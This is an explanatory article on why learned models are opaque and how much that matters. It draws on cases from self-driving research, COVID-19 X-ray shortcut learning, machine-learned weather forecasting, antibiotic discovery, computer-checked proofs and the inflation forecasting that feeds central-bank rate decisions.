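# The opacity of machine learning in high-stakes decisions: interest rates, finance and science

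## What does it mean to call a learned model a black box?

In machine learning, a black box is a model whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot follow. The term applies mostly to learned models, in which an algorithm fits the rules to data, rather than to ordinary software, in which a person writes them. Lenders use learned models to judge loan applications, and physicists use them to reconstruct the tracks of particles. Many of these models predict well, but even their makers often cannot say how they reach a particular answer. This opacity matters most when somebody has to justify a decision or hopes to learn something from the prediction.

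*Can we open the black box of AI?* (2016), a feature by Davide Castelvecchi in the journal Nature, describes an early case from self-driving vehicles. In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a robotics graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was teaching a computer to steer a Humvee. The computer took in camera images of the road and learned to copy his steering. The Humvee drove itself well until it approached a bridge and suddenly swerved, and Pomerleau avoided a crash only by grabbing the wheel. He found the cause only after extensive tests of the software's responses to different images. The system had been using the roadside grass to determine the road's direction, and the look of the bridge made it steer wrongly.

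Pomerleau's thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), contains a fuller account of what appears to be the same incident, though some details differ. The road is a four-lane divided highway, not the city streets Castelvecchi describes. The system had trained on two miles of it and drove about four miles alone before it reached a bridge with concrete barriers where the grass had been. Pomerleau did test the system, comparing its steering with a person's on 180 images, and on the 32 that showed a guardrail the error more than doubled. But he also looked inside it. A plot of its connection strengths showed large values for the upper corners of the image, where the grass had always been, and little use of the centre and bottom.

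The mistake made statistical sense, because on the training stretch a bigger patch of grass meant that the vehicle was further to the left and should turn right. Pomerleau argued that much longer training might not have removed the habit, because grass is a good guide over many miles and fails only in rare places such as bridges. Once he knew the cause, he could look for a remedy. He first added random speckle to the training images, but this made the steering worse because it hid the thin lane markings and left the patch of grass visible. He then inserted artificial objects into the images, mostly near the upper corners, so that the corners were no longer a reliable guide. The retrained system crossed the bridge and drove 21.2 miles before a person had to step in.

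Pomerleau concluded that neural networks, the kind of model he had used, "are not just black boxes". Castelvecchi, writing about the same vehicle 25 years later, said such networks were as opaque as the brain. Knowing what the algorithm fits, and how much of it, helps explain how both could have a point.

### From a fitted line to a neural network

To build a learned model, somebody chooses a general form with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and collects examples with known answers. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters until the model's answers are close to the known ones.

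Linear regression is the simplest case. Suppose a lender wants to estimate the monthly rent of a flat from its floor area and has three examples: flats of 40, 60 and 80 square metres that rent for 1,000, 1,170 and 1,400 euros. The form is a straight line,

rent = a + b × area,

and the usual rule picks the a and b that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. Here that gives a = 590 and b = 10. The line misses the three rents by 10, 20 and 10 euros, and no other line has a smaller sum of squares. Anyone can read the coefficient b: each extra square metre adds 10 euros to the estimate. With more inputs the formula gains one term for each, and each coefficient gives the change in the prediction when its input rises by one unit and the others stay put. (That is a fact about the model. Whether a larger floor area causes a higher rent is a separate matter.)

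A decision tree replaces the line with a series of questions. The algorithm tries many questions, such as whether the flat is larger than 50 square metres, and keeps the one that splits the examples into the two groups with the most similar rents inside each. It then repeats the search within each group. The prediction for a new flat is the average rent of its group. For a flat of 62 square metres, the whole reasoning might be that it is larger than 50 square metres but not larger than 70, so the predicted rent is 1,170 euros.

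A small change in the data can produce a quite different tree. A random forest reduces this instability by growing hundreds of trees, each on a random resample of the examples, and averaging their predictions. The forest is harder to understand than a single tree, though usually more accurate. A patient reader could still follow any one of the trees, but the forest's answer is the average of perhaps 500 different paths, so no single path explains it. Even one tree is hard to follow if it is big enough. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, cites work suggesting that people can grasp only about seven rules or nodes.

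A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies every input it receives by a connection strength, or weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve g:

h = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + c).

The next layer takes these h values as its own inputs. The curve matters, because without it the whole stack would reduce to one large linear regression. Training starts from random weights. The algorithm measures the error E on a set of examples, works out how E would change if each weight were slightly larger, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

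w ← w − η ∂E/∂w,

where η sets the size of the step. Then it does the same again, many times over. Pomerleau's system needed about 100 such rounds, or some four minutes of watching a person drive.

Pomerleau's network was tiny by later standards. In the lecture slides *ALVINN*, named after the system, Waibel counts 960 inputs (one for each point of a 30-by-32 image), 4 units in the middle layer, and 30 outputs for the possible steering directions. The network has 3,994 weights, none of which holds a rule such as "follow the grass". In one of the networks that Pomerleau examined, a single middle unit responded to a road slightly left of centre and also to one slightly right of centre, and it supported a shallow turn in either direction. Only the combined activity of several units determined the direction of the turn. Another unit seemed to detect the left edge of the road, but it also had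 a column of large weights on the far right of the image, which Pomerleau called puzzling and could not fit into his interpretation.

Swapping two units in a network's middle layer, along with all their connections, changes the order of the weights but not the outputs. A middle layer of 4 units can be arranged in 24 such ways. A weight's position in the list therefore does not give it a meaning, as a regression coefficient's does; any meaning lies in patterns across many weights. Fitting a regression to the same data always gives the same line, unless some inputs duplicate one another, but training a network from different random starts generally gives different weights. It is also hard to trace a given weight back to the examples that produced it.

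Pomerleau's confidence was therefore reasonable for a network whose weights could be pictured on one page. In his more exact technique, which he called sensitivity analysis, he moved a road across the image in small steps and recorded each unit's response and its effect on the steering. The technique requires inputs that vary smoothly along a few important dimensions, and he warned that such dimensions might be harder to find in other tasks, such as speech recognition. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, which is about 44 million times as many as the steering network.

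### Three sources of opacity

A model may be opaque to the people it affects for reasons other than its size. In a 2016 paper on opacity in machine learning, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: secrecy, lack of expertise, and complexity that remains an obstacle even for experts with full access. These require different remedies, but public debate about "opening the black box" often treats them as one problem.

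Secrecy is the easiest kind of opacity to understand. A company may keep a model secret to protect a product or to stop people from gaming it. Disclosure solves this if it covers the right things. An ordinary program's rules are in its code, but a learned model's code may be a textbook routine, and one lender's model differs from another's in its fitted parameters and the data behind them. A lender that published only its code would tell a rejected applicant almost nothing about the decision.

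Publishing a model does little, at least directly, to help people who lack the expertise to read it. Even a regression with three coefficients is obscure to someone who has never seen one. Teaching helps, and so does an auditor or supervisor who can read the model on the public's behalf. Disclosure is useful here mainly because it gives auditors and supervisors access to the model.

Disclosure helps least when a model is opaque because of its complexity. Pomerleau had written the program, chosen the training road and could print every weight, but he still needed tests and plots to discover that his driving network relied on the grass beside the road. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues make the same point about current language models: even when the developer has made the weights public, it remains hard to assess how the model will behave and where its limits lie. A computer could list every multiplication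 between input and output, but even a correct and complete list would not give a person a reason for the result. Opacity also depends on a model's size, so the type of model alone does not determine it. A person can work through a neural network of two or three units with pencil and paper, while a decision tree with 100,000 branches is a black box to any human reader.

In practice, a model can be opaque for several reasons at once. When a bank licenses a language model, the vendor may be unwilling to describe how it trained the model, the bank's staff may never have built one, and the model may be too complex for even the vendor's engineers to understand fully. Better contract terms would address the vendor's secrecy but not the model's complexity.

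Opacity also depends on who is looking and how long they have. Crooked Timber (2026), an academic blog, paraphrases the philosopher Paul Humphreys, for whom a process is opaque when the person responsible for a decision cannot survey its steps in time. On that view, a model may be opaque to a loan officer with ten minutes but less so to a validation team with six months. The post also describes other people's minds, and sometimes one's own, as opaque in this sense. *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026), from the same blog, adds that when a firm redesigns its work around language models, steps that people could once check may drop out, making the firm's own procedure harder to survey too.

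### Interpretability and explainability

Interpretability and explainability are both used as opposites of opacity, and they are often confused. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues define interpretability as the extent to which a human can understand a model's inner workings, or how it arrives at an answer, and explainability as the extent to which someone can explain to a human why it gave that answer. An interpretable model is also explainable, since a person who can follow its steps can report them. But an explainable model need not be interpretable, because someone can offer reasons for a black box's output by studying its behaviour from outside. Pomerleau's weight plots were an attempt to interpret his network. He also explained its output by comparing images with and without guardrails, which someone could have done without looking inside the network.

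Not everybody uses the words this way, and some authors treat them as synonyms. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note in a footnote that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reverses them, using explainability for how a decision was made and interpretability for why it was made and what it means to the user. Official definitions of explainability also vary. The OECD's is about giving the people affected information that they can easily understand. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority defines it as how far somebody can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms, which is close to what the Financial Stability Institute paper means by interpretability. A firm that has to supply an "explainable" model therefore needs to know whose definition applies. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect supervisors to conclude that a model is explainable to a certain extent, rather than simply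 explainable or not, with the threshold depending on the use.

Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes how a model works overall, such as "The network steers by the upper corners of the image." A local explanation identifies what drove one output, such as "On this image, the bright guardrail at the upper left pushed the steering off course." Developers, validators and regulators mostly need global explanations, while a customer who has been refused a loan wants a local one. Techniques such as Shapley values, which divide a single prediction among the model's inputs, start with local explanations. These do not necessarily combine into a global one, because an input that mattered in one case may be irrelevant in the next. On the stretch of highway where Pomerleau trained his system, local explanations would have seemed sensible, such as that it steered right because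 there was a lot of grass. Nobody would have suspected from them what would happen at a bridge.

### What the researchers in the Nature feature wanted

How much this matters depends on what one wants from a model, and the researchers in Castelvecchi's feature wanted different things. Castelvecchi, a staff reporter, recounts published work and what scientists told him, but tests nothing himself. The quotations are good evidence of what informed people worried about in 2016, but weaker evidence that their worries were justified.

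Vincenzo Innocente, a physicist at the European particle-physics laboratory CERN, was not satisfied with a machine that could tell cats from dogs. He held that a scientist wants to be able to state the difference. Michael Tyka, a biophysicist and programmer at Google, complained that the knowledge "gets baked into the network, rather than into us", so that if anything has understood the matter, it is the network. Taken literally, that last part is doubtful, since a network that steers by grass has hardly understood roads. But his complaint still holds, because people can receive a correct prediction and remain as ignorant as before.

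The feature also describes a finding that gives some support to such worries. In 2014 Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of Wyoming, and his team found that image-recognition networks were easy to fool. The networks labelled wiggly lines as a starfish and black-and-yellow stripes as a school bus, and the same patterns fooled networks trained on different data. Good scores on ordinary photographs had not revealed this weakness.

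Zoubin Ghahramani, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge, thought that deep learning (the training of large, many-layered networks) was the wrong tool for many problems where people need answers they can easily interpret. His program, the Automatic Statistician, looks for trends and anomalies in a data set and reports its conclusions with a detailed explanation of its reasoning. Castelvecchi also describes Eureqa, which Hod Lipson and Michael Schmidt introduced in 2009. It combines mathematical building blocks by trial and error until it finds a formula that fits the data, and it rediscovered laws of Newtonian physics from the motion of pendulums. Lipson estimates that a Eureqa model has about a dozen parameters. Other computer scientists answered that such methods may work well on problems that arrive as abstract facts but less well on perception, where the facts must first be extracted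 from raw data such as images.

Stéphane Mallat, an applied mathematician at the École Polytechnique near Paris, doubted that a short account always exists. "There are things we cannot verbalize," he said, giving the example of a doctor who can offer some reasons for a diagnosis but took 20 years to become good because the knowledge is not in books. Pierre Baldi, of the University of California, Irvine, added that scientists trust their own brains without knowing how they work. Mallat's view does not quite contradict Innocente's, because Innocente was describing the purpose of science and Mallat was describing a limit the world may place on it. If the weather or the stock market has no compact description, a model simple enough to read will have to leave something out, and researchers can only determine how much case by case. The doctor example supports Mallat less than it seems to, though,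 because a colleague can question a doctor about the reasons he or she does give.

Ellie Dobson, director of data science at the analytics firm Arundo in Oslo, was concerned with accountability. If a decision on UK interest rates went wrong, she said, the Bank of England could not say that "the black box made me do it". Even if a model were right nine times in ten, somebody at the Bank would have to account for the decision it got wrong. Her example was hypothetical. She did not speak for the Bank, and the feature reports no case in which the Bank had let a learned model set the rate.

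## Can scientists rely on a model they do not understand?

Castelvecchi's feature, reprinted in Scientific American, describes a hypothetical case from Andrea Vedaldi, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford. A neural network is trained on old mammograms, labelled to show which women later developed breast cancer. It might then flag an apparently healthy woman's tissue because of markers that predict cancer but are unknown to doctors. Even if the network's predictions were very accurate, the woman might have to decide whether to have a preventive mastectomy without anyone being able to tell her what the risk factor is.

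A scientist who does not know what the marker is cannot investigate whether it causes the cancer or only accompanies it, or whether a drug could remove it. The doctor cannot judge whether the prediction applies to this particular woman. If the marker were a kind of scarring, for example, a doctor who knew that could point out that hers came from an old operation. The patient has no explanation of the prediction to weigh when deciding whether to have the surgery. Vedaldi compared her with a woman who has a genetic variant known to raise the risk substantially. That woman's choice is also hard, but she can read about other carriers, and her sister can take the same test.

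A good record of predictions would partly make up for not understanding the model. If 60 of every 100 women with a certain score had developed cancer within ten years, the patient would know her odds, provided that she resembled those women and that the network was responding to their tissue. It might instead have been responding to, for example, the type of scanner used in clinics that treat high-risk families. Something similar happened with chest X-rays in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic.

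### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

In 2020 several research groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that networks of this kind got most of their accuracy from signs of where an image came from. They copied a popular network design and the usual way of assembling the training images. The 112,120 images without COVID-19 came from a single American hospital, while the 408 images with it came from figures in scientific articles and from websites. Every systematic difference between the two collections, such as the style of the letter that marks the patient's left or right side, therefore matched the presence or absence of the disease exactly. Like the grass beside Pomerleau's training road, these differences were reliable only while conditions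 stayed the same.

DeGrave and colleagues tested the networks first on images held back from the training collections, and then on images from hospitals in the region of Valencia, Spain. They also trained networks on the Spanish images and tested them on the others. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network gives a higher score to a random image with COVID-19 than to a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect network has an AUC of 1. The networks scored about 0.99 on the held-back images but only 0.76 or 0.70 on the outside images, depending on the training set. DeGrave and colleagues describe this as a loss of half the predictive performance, which fits if performance means the margin over guessing, which fell from 0.49 to 0.26 or 0.20.

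The networks trained in Spain did poorly, which surprised the researchers. They had expected fewer shortcuts because the images with and without COVID-19 came from the same region. Simpler models, including a logistic regression, showed the same gap, so the size of the network was not the cause.

The drop showed that something was wrong but not what, so the researchers made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contributed most to the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often the left or right marker, the corners of the image or the diaphragm. To check the maps, the researchers swapped the markers between an image with COVID-19 and an image without it. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 for the image without the disease rose from about one in a million to about even. When they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size instead, only about four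 had a larger effect.

Outside testing would not have caught every such shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks can detect a patient's sex from X-rays in either collection. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both collections, a network could score well on both by detecting men. The researchers concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of the disease itself.

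The models probably harmed few patients. According to the Allen School (2021), the university's school of computer science, DeGrave thought clinical use of these models was rare or nonexistent because doctors usually relied on laboratory tests. At least one of the models did reach several hospitals, though perhaps only for research. The same problem occurs with other conditions. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) gives as examples pen marks in pictures of skin lesions and chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs. Doctors use chest drains to treat collapsed lungs, so a network that relies on drains finds patients whom doctors have already diagnosed.

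### A track record in weather forecasting

Weather forecasters have better grounds for relying on a black box. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has forecast the weather for decades by solving equations for the motion of the atmosphere. Since 25 February 2025 it has also run a machine-learning model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), in regular service. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The network takes in the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and predicts the state six hours from now. It then uses that prediction as input for the next step, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps, or about two and a half minutes on a single graphics processor.

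The network learned from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, for 1979 to 2022, without being given the equations of motion. It was then trained further on its own forecasts up to three days ahead. In July 2025 ECMWF added an ensemble version, which produces 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible weather (ECMWF, 2025). A second version of the ensemble model went live on 12 May 2026. ECMWF still runs its physics-based model alongside the network.

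Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that learned weather models typically have errors 5 to 15% lower than the physics-based model for forecasts several days ahead. Their rain forecasts are about 10% better, which gives between half a day and a day of extra warning. They also predict the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately, but they make the cyclones too weak. For the ensemble version, ECMWF reports gains of up to 25%, but worse results for temperature high in the atmosphere. The advantage is less clear for wind near the ground. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) found no regional pattern in which either ensemble was consistently better.

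The X-ray networks also had excellent scores, but on images from the collections that had produced their training data. A weather model is tested on new weather every day, and forecasters find out within days whether it was right. They can check thousands of forecasts in every season without knowing anything about the model's weights. But this record is a less reliable guide to how the model will perform in weather unlike that of the past, which is when people most need warnings.

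In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues found that three learned models underestimated how often temperature and wind records were broken and by how much. The errors grew with the margin by which a record was broken. They took this as a sign that such models cannot extrapolate. But the models they tested give a single forecast, and training had pushed that forecast towards the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 38 or 42 degrees and the record is 41, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 40, so a perfectly trained model will not predict a record. A single run of a physics-based model might produce 42 and appear better at predicting records.

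Ensembles allow a fairer test because one can compare how much probability each gave to a record. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) did this for heat over land in 2022. Between 39 and 45% of the records lay above every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% and 11 to 21% for two learned ensembles. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based figure to 9 to 16%, but that ensemble still did worse than the learned ones on scores that also count false alarms. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four learned ensembles with the physics-based one for the same year. The learned models' lead grew when heat records were broken by larger margins, but shrank when wind records were.

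Wessel and colleagues found that the physics-based ensemble predicted heat records too rarely, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it predicted the most extreme ones too often. The two studies used different reconstructions of the actual weather as the truth, and Van Velthoven and colleagues show that this choice alone can reverse a ranking of models. Even a model's track record therefore depends on which reconstruction it is checked against. Both studies also compare the ensembles for only one year, 2022. Still, their results make it hard to claim that learned models generally fail when the weather goes beyond the range of their training data.

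The learned models' record also depends partly on physics-based models. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) notes that these generally supply the learned models' training data and starting conditions. When ECMWF upgraded its physics-based model in May 2026, it had to retrain the AIFS on data from the new version. When the old and new AIFS were compared, each starting from the data of its own period, scores fell most in the Arctic. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that the retrained model did better than the old one when both started from the new data.

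### Have the weather models learned physics?

A model could forecast well because it has learned something like the laws of motion, or because it has learned which patterns tend to follow which. Some early outputs suggested the second. Before its 2025 update, the AIFS often predicted negative amounts of rain, and sometimes more rain from convection (rising warm air) than rain in total. Moldovan and colleagues supplied the missing rule themselves, by adding a last layer that turns negative rain into zero and calculates convective rain as a share of the total. This fixed the problem, and the rain forecasts improved as well.

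Researchers have also run experiments on the models, much as they would on a physical system. *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2023) describes four experiments on Pangu-Weather, a learned model. In each, the researchers disturbed the atmosphere at one place and judged the model's response physically realistic. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) covers four models. Partway through a 60-day forecast, the researchers replaced one variable, such as temperature, with its true values and checked whether the other variables also improved, as they would in real weather. Two of the models spread the correction sensibly, even in the tropics, but results differed widely across the four.

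The models did worse on other tests. In large-scale atmospheric flow, energy tends to pass from small motions to larger ones. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) looked for this transfer in four learned ensembles, including one from the AIFS. The three purely learned models had realistic amounts of energy but did not transfer it in the right direction. The fourth, NeuralGCM, which has a physics-based core, did. The test used forecasts from a single starting date, so it needs repeating, but it shows that a model can forecast skilfully and still get the energy flow wrong.

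Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. They trained networks to run the weather backwards. This should hardly work, because friction and mixing destroy information about the past, and solving the equations backwards makes small errors grow very quickly. Yet one network gave useful "forecasts" up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. The networks also lacked the butterfly effect in its strict sense, in which smaller initial errors grow faster, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less.

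The researchers traced both oddities to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. They tested the idea on Lorenz 96, a set of equations that serves as a toy atmosphere, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on all the variables at the finest time step behaved like the equations: they could not run backwards, and small errors grew quickly. But they forecast the slow variables about seven times worse than networks that had seen only the slow variables at longer intervals. Pangu-Weather shows a similar pattern. The version that moves in steps of 24 hours is useful for 9.3 days, and the version that moves in steps of one hour for 2.0 days, though its errors grow in a more realistic way. (The hourly version also has to reuse its own output 24 times a day, which may account for some of the difference. The toy atmosphere is cleaner evidence.)

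If this is right, the learned models forecast well partly because some of the physics is missing. They reproduce the average effect of small motions on large ones, but not the rapid growth of errors that small motions cause. This isn't a problem for forecasting, but a scientist who used such a model as a stand-in for the atmosphere, for example to study how errors spread, would get a wrong answer despite the model's excellent forecasting record.

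### What researchers have learned by opening models

Scientists have sometimes learned something new by looking inside a model. For example, in *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (Nature, 2024), Felix Wong and colleagues measured how well 39,312 compounds stopped bacteria and how toxic they were to human cells. They used the results to train graph neural networks, which treat a molecule as atoms joined by bonds. The networks then predicted both properties for 12,076,365 more compounds, a figure also given in *Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research*.

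Wong and colleagues went beyond the ordinary black-box result, a list of high-scoring molecules, and looked for the part of each molecule responsible for its score. A search algorithm trimmed away atoms and bonds in many ways to find a small fragment that still scored highly by itself. Fragments that several molecules shared pointed to possible new classes of antibiotic. The researchers tested 283 compounds in the laboratory, and one class worked against two kinds of drug-resistant bacteria, including MRSA. It also reduced MRSA infections in mice.

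*Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*, a review, contrasts this with halicin, an antibiotic that Jonathan Stokes and colleagues found in 2020 with a network that gave no such reasons. The contrast is real but easy to overstate. The fragments improved the search and gave chemists a hypothesis about structure to guide further work, but they did not explain how the compound kills bacteria. Stokes and colleagues worked that out for halicin in the laboratory. Laboratory tests also established that the drug worked in both cases, so the case for the antibiotic does not rest on the network's explanations.

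Symbolic regression, the method behind Eureqa, yields something closer to a law. The program scores each candidate formula by its error plus a penalty for its length, so it selects a longer formula only if it fits noticeably better. Since 2009 researchers have learned to apply this method to neural networks as well as to raw data. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a network on 30 years of motion of the Sun, planets and large moons. They then searched for a formula that matched the forces the network had learned, and recovered Newton's law of gravitation. They had built Newton's second and third laws into the network and knew the right answer, so this is better evidence that the method can work than that it will find unknown laws. A similar method had already produced a new formula in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep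 Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), by Miles Cranmer and colleagues. The formula predicts the concentration of dark matter from the matter nearby, and it was more accurate on unfamiliar data than the network it came from.

The weather experiments of 2026 may be the more important example. They produced no formula, but scientists learned something by studying an opaque model. One older estimate held that forecasting from past data alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records, but the learned models do it with about 40. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that theories of how far ahead anyone can predict the weather therefore need revision, and their account of the missing small motions is a start.

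### A proof that is certainly right

Knowing that a result is right is more clearly separate from understanding it in mathematics than in laboratory science. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. By the next day there was a version in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). The result implies two other central conjectures of analysis in every dimension. One is the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room one needs to turn a needle, which human mathematicians had settled in three dimensions only in 2025.

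The proof assistant Lean accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed rules, regardless of how anyone came up with it. People still have to check that the formal statement of the theorem expresses the conjecture, but this is a far smaller task than checking the proof. The opacity of the model that wrote the proof therefore gives no reason to doubt the theorem. Readers can inspect every step of the proof, though they may not learn from it why the theorem is true or what else the same approach could prove.

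Mathematicians have made a similar complaint about computer proofs. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Paul Halmos objected in 1990 that the proof in effect relied on an oracle, and he found it hard to say what anyone had learned from it. William Thurston, in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), thought the controversy reflected people's desire to understand the theorem as well as know that it was true, and had little to do with doubts about correctness.

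Appel and Haken understood their own strategy and left only the checking of cases to the computer. When a model supplies the strategy too, perhaps nobody understands it at first. But a written argument is easier to learn from than a thousand cases, and mathematicians can study, shorten and teach it. So the lack of understanding may be temporary, which it need not be for the weights of a weather model.

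### How philosophers see the problem

Eamon Duede, in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023), argues that philosophers have worried too much about opacity because they have not paid enough attention to how scientists use these models. He relies on an old distinction between arriving at an idea and justifying it. A chemist who gets an idea from a dream does not need to explain how the dream worked to justify the idea. Similarly, a scientist can get an idea from an opaque network, provided that he or she then supports it by other means.

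One of Duede's examples comes from the mathematics of knots. Alex Davies and colleagues, in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), trained a network to predict a number called a knot's signature from measurements of the knot's geometry. It predicted well, which suggested a connection that nobody had known about, and an attribution method showed that three of the measurements mattered most. The mathematicians guessed a formula that agreed with several large data sets but turned out to have exceptions. They then amended it and proved the new version, which would hold even if the network had been right by accident.

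Duede's argument also applies to the antibiotics and the local smoothing proof, but not to models whose output people act on directly. Forecasters issue storm warnings without first confirming the forecast by other means, and the X-ray networks were supposed to provide diagnoses rather than suggestions to be checked.

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Emily Sullivan argues that "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to a phenomenon, is what prevents people from understanding the phenomenon through the model. She denies that complexity or opacity is the obstacle. She cites a network that classifies skin lesions. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to melanoma, so the network can add to their understanding even though they cannot follow how it works. A network said to predict people's sexual orientation from photographs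 of their faces has no such evidence behind it, and it may have been picking up grooming or the style of the picture.

Sullivan's view fits much of the evidence. The X-ray networks failed because nothing tied them to the disease, and the experiments on weather models are attempts to establish the kind of link she has in mind. But her own example shows a difficulty, because some networks for skin lesions have relied on pen marks. Knowing that moles are related to melanoma does not show that a particular network is using the mole. To find that out, somebody has to examine the network or at least experiment on it. Scientists therefore need evidence about the model as well as the disease, and opacity makes evidence about the model harder to get. It would be harder still in Vedaldi's case, because the marker there is unknown to medicine.

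Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist, and Molly Crockett, a psychologist, are more concerned with how these tools affect the scientists who use them than with single results. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), they warn that researchers may believe they understand a phenomenon because they have a model that predicts it. Researchers may also think they are exploring every hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit the tool, or assume that the tool reflects no particular point of view. Scientists could then produce more research while understanding less. The argument rests mainly on psychological research about how people overrate their own understanding, and the paper does not measure how often scientists who use AI do this.

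This could happen to a field as a whole even if Duede is right about every individual discovery. A meteorologist who took good forecasts as proof that the model contained the right physics would have fallen for the first of these illusions. Meteorologists instead tested whether it did and published the failures, which counts somewhat against the pessimistic view. But they had an established theory to test against, and fields without one are probably more at risk.

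### Outputs that somebody can check

In all these cases, how much the opacity matters depends largely on whether somebody can check the output without relying on the model. A proof checker can check a proof before anyone uses the theorem. A laboratory test of a new compound is slower and costs more, but it also comes before any patient takes the drug. People act on a weather forecast before anyone can check it, but forecasters trust it because they have checked so many earlier ones.

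A check on a model has to be independent and cover the conditions in which people will use the model. The first tests of the X-ray networks met neither requirement, because the test images contained the same shortcuts as the training images. A laboratory test would have been an independent check on each diagnosis, but a hospital that ran one for every patient would have little need for the network.

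When researchers extend weather models to the climate, they can no longer rely on a record of tested forecasts. Governments have to act on a projection for 2080 before anyone can compare it with the outcome, and a good record on ten-day forecasts is weak evidence that a model will be accurate for a warmer planet. Hassanzadeh and colleagues suspect that the physics missing from the training data matters most for such long simulations. Whether a climate model has learned physics is a practical question, because scientists have little other evidence for judging its projections.

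The predictions of Vedaldi's mammogram network are even harder to check. A prediction that a woman will develop cancer may take ten years to check, and if she has the operation, nobody will ever know whether the prediction was correct. Doctors could follow the women who decline, but those women may differ from the ones who accept. A central bank that used a learned model to set interest rates would have a similar problem. It makes only a few decisions a year, and each one changes the inflation that the bank would have to use to judge the forecast.

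## How far do learned models shape interest-rate decisions?

No central bank has been reported to let a learned model choose its policy rate, the interest rate it sets to steer inflation, but learned models do help prepare the decision. The clearest case is the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets rates for the euro area. Since the end of 2022, its economists have used a random forest to judge how far inflation might differ from their projections.

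### From the data to the vote

Rate decisions start with data that arrive late. When the ECB's Governing Council met on 19 March 2026, the latest euro-area inflation figure was 1.9%, for February. But the conflict in Iran had intensified on 28 February, and energy prices had surged. The first official estimate for March came out on 31 March, twelve days after the decision.

Economists fill such gaps with a short-term forecast, which they call a nowcast when it covers the current month. The Central Bank of Ireland, whose governor sits on the council, updates one every week from 47 series, such as commodity prices, business surveys and early national price figures. Its estimate for March rose from 1.88% in the week before the conflict intensified to 2.39% a week later. The final figure was 2.6%. The bank's economists fitted the model to data, but they chose a linear one partly so that they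 could work out which new figures moved the estimate. They noted that critics often call random forests and neural networks "black boxes", and that policymakers may care almost as much about the source of a revision as about the estimate itself.

Every quarter, economists at the ECB and the national central banks (together, the Eurosystem) produce a baseline projection, their view of the most likely path of inflation and growth. They start from models, most of them linear, and use judgement to adjust the results, for example to allow for a coming tax rise that does not yet appear in the data. They then assess the risks, the chances that inflation will turn out well above or below the baseline. According to *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence* (Arce, Klieber and colleagues, 2026), the ECB has used its forest for both the short-term forecast and the risk assessment.

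*FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) describes how meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates in the United States, usually proceed. Staff economists present forecasts and alternative scenarios, members read out prepared statements, and the committee then discusses and votes. Few members dissent. A learned model can influence the decision only indirectly, through the forecasts and charts in the staff briefing.

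### How a forest gives a range instead of a number

The ECB's model is a quantile regression forest. It keeps the past outcomes that an ordinary random forest would average into a single prediction, and uses them to estimate a whole distribution of possible outcomes.

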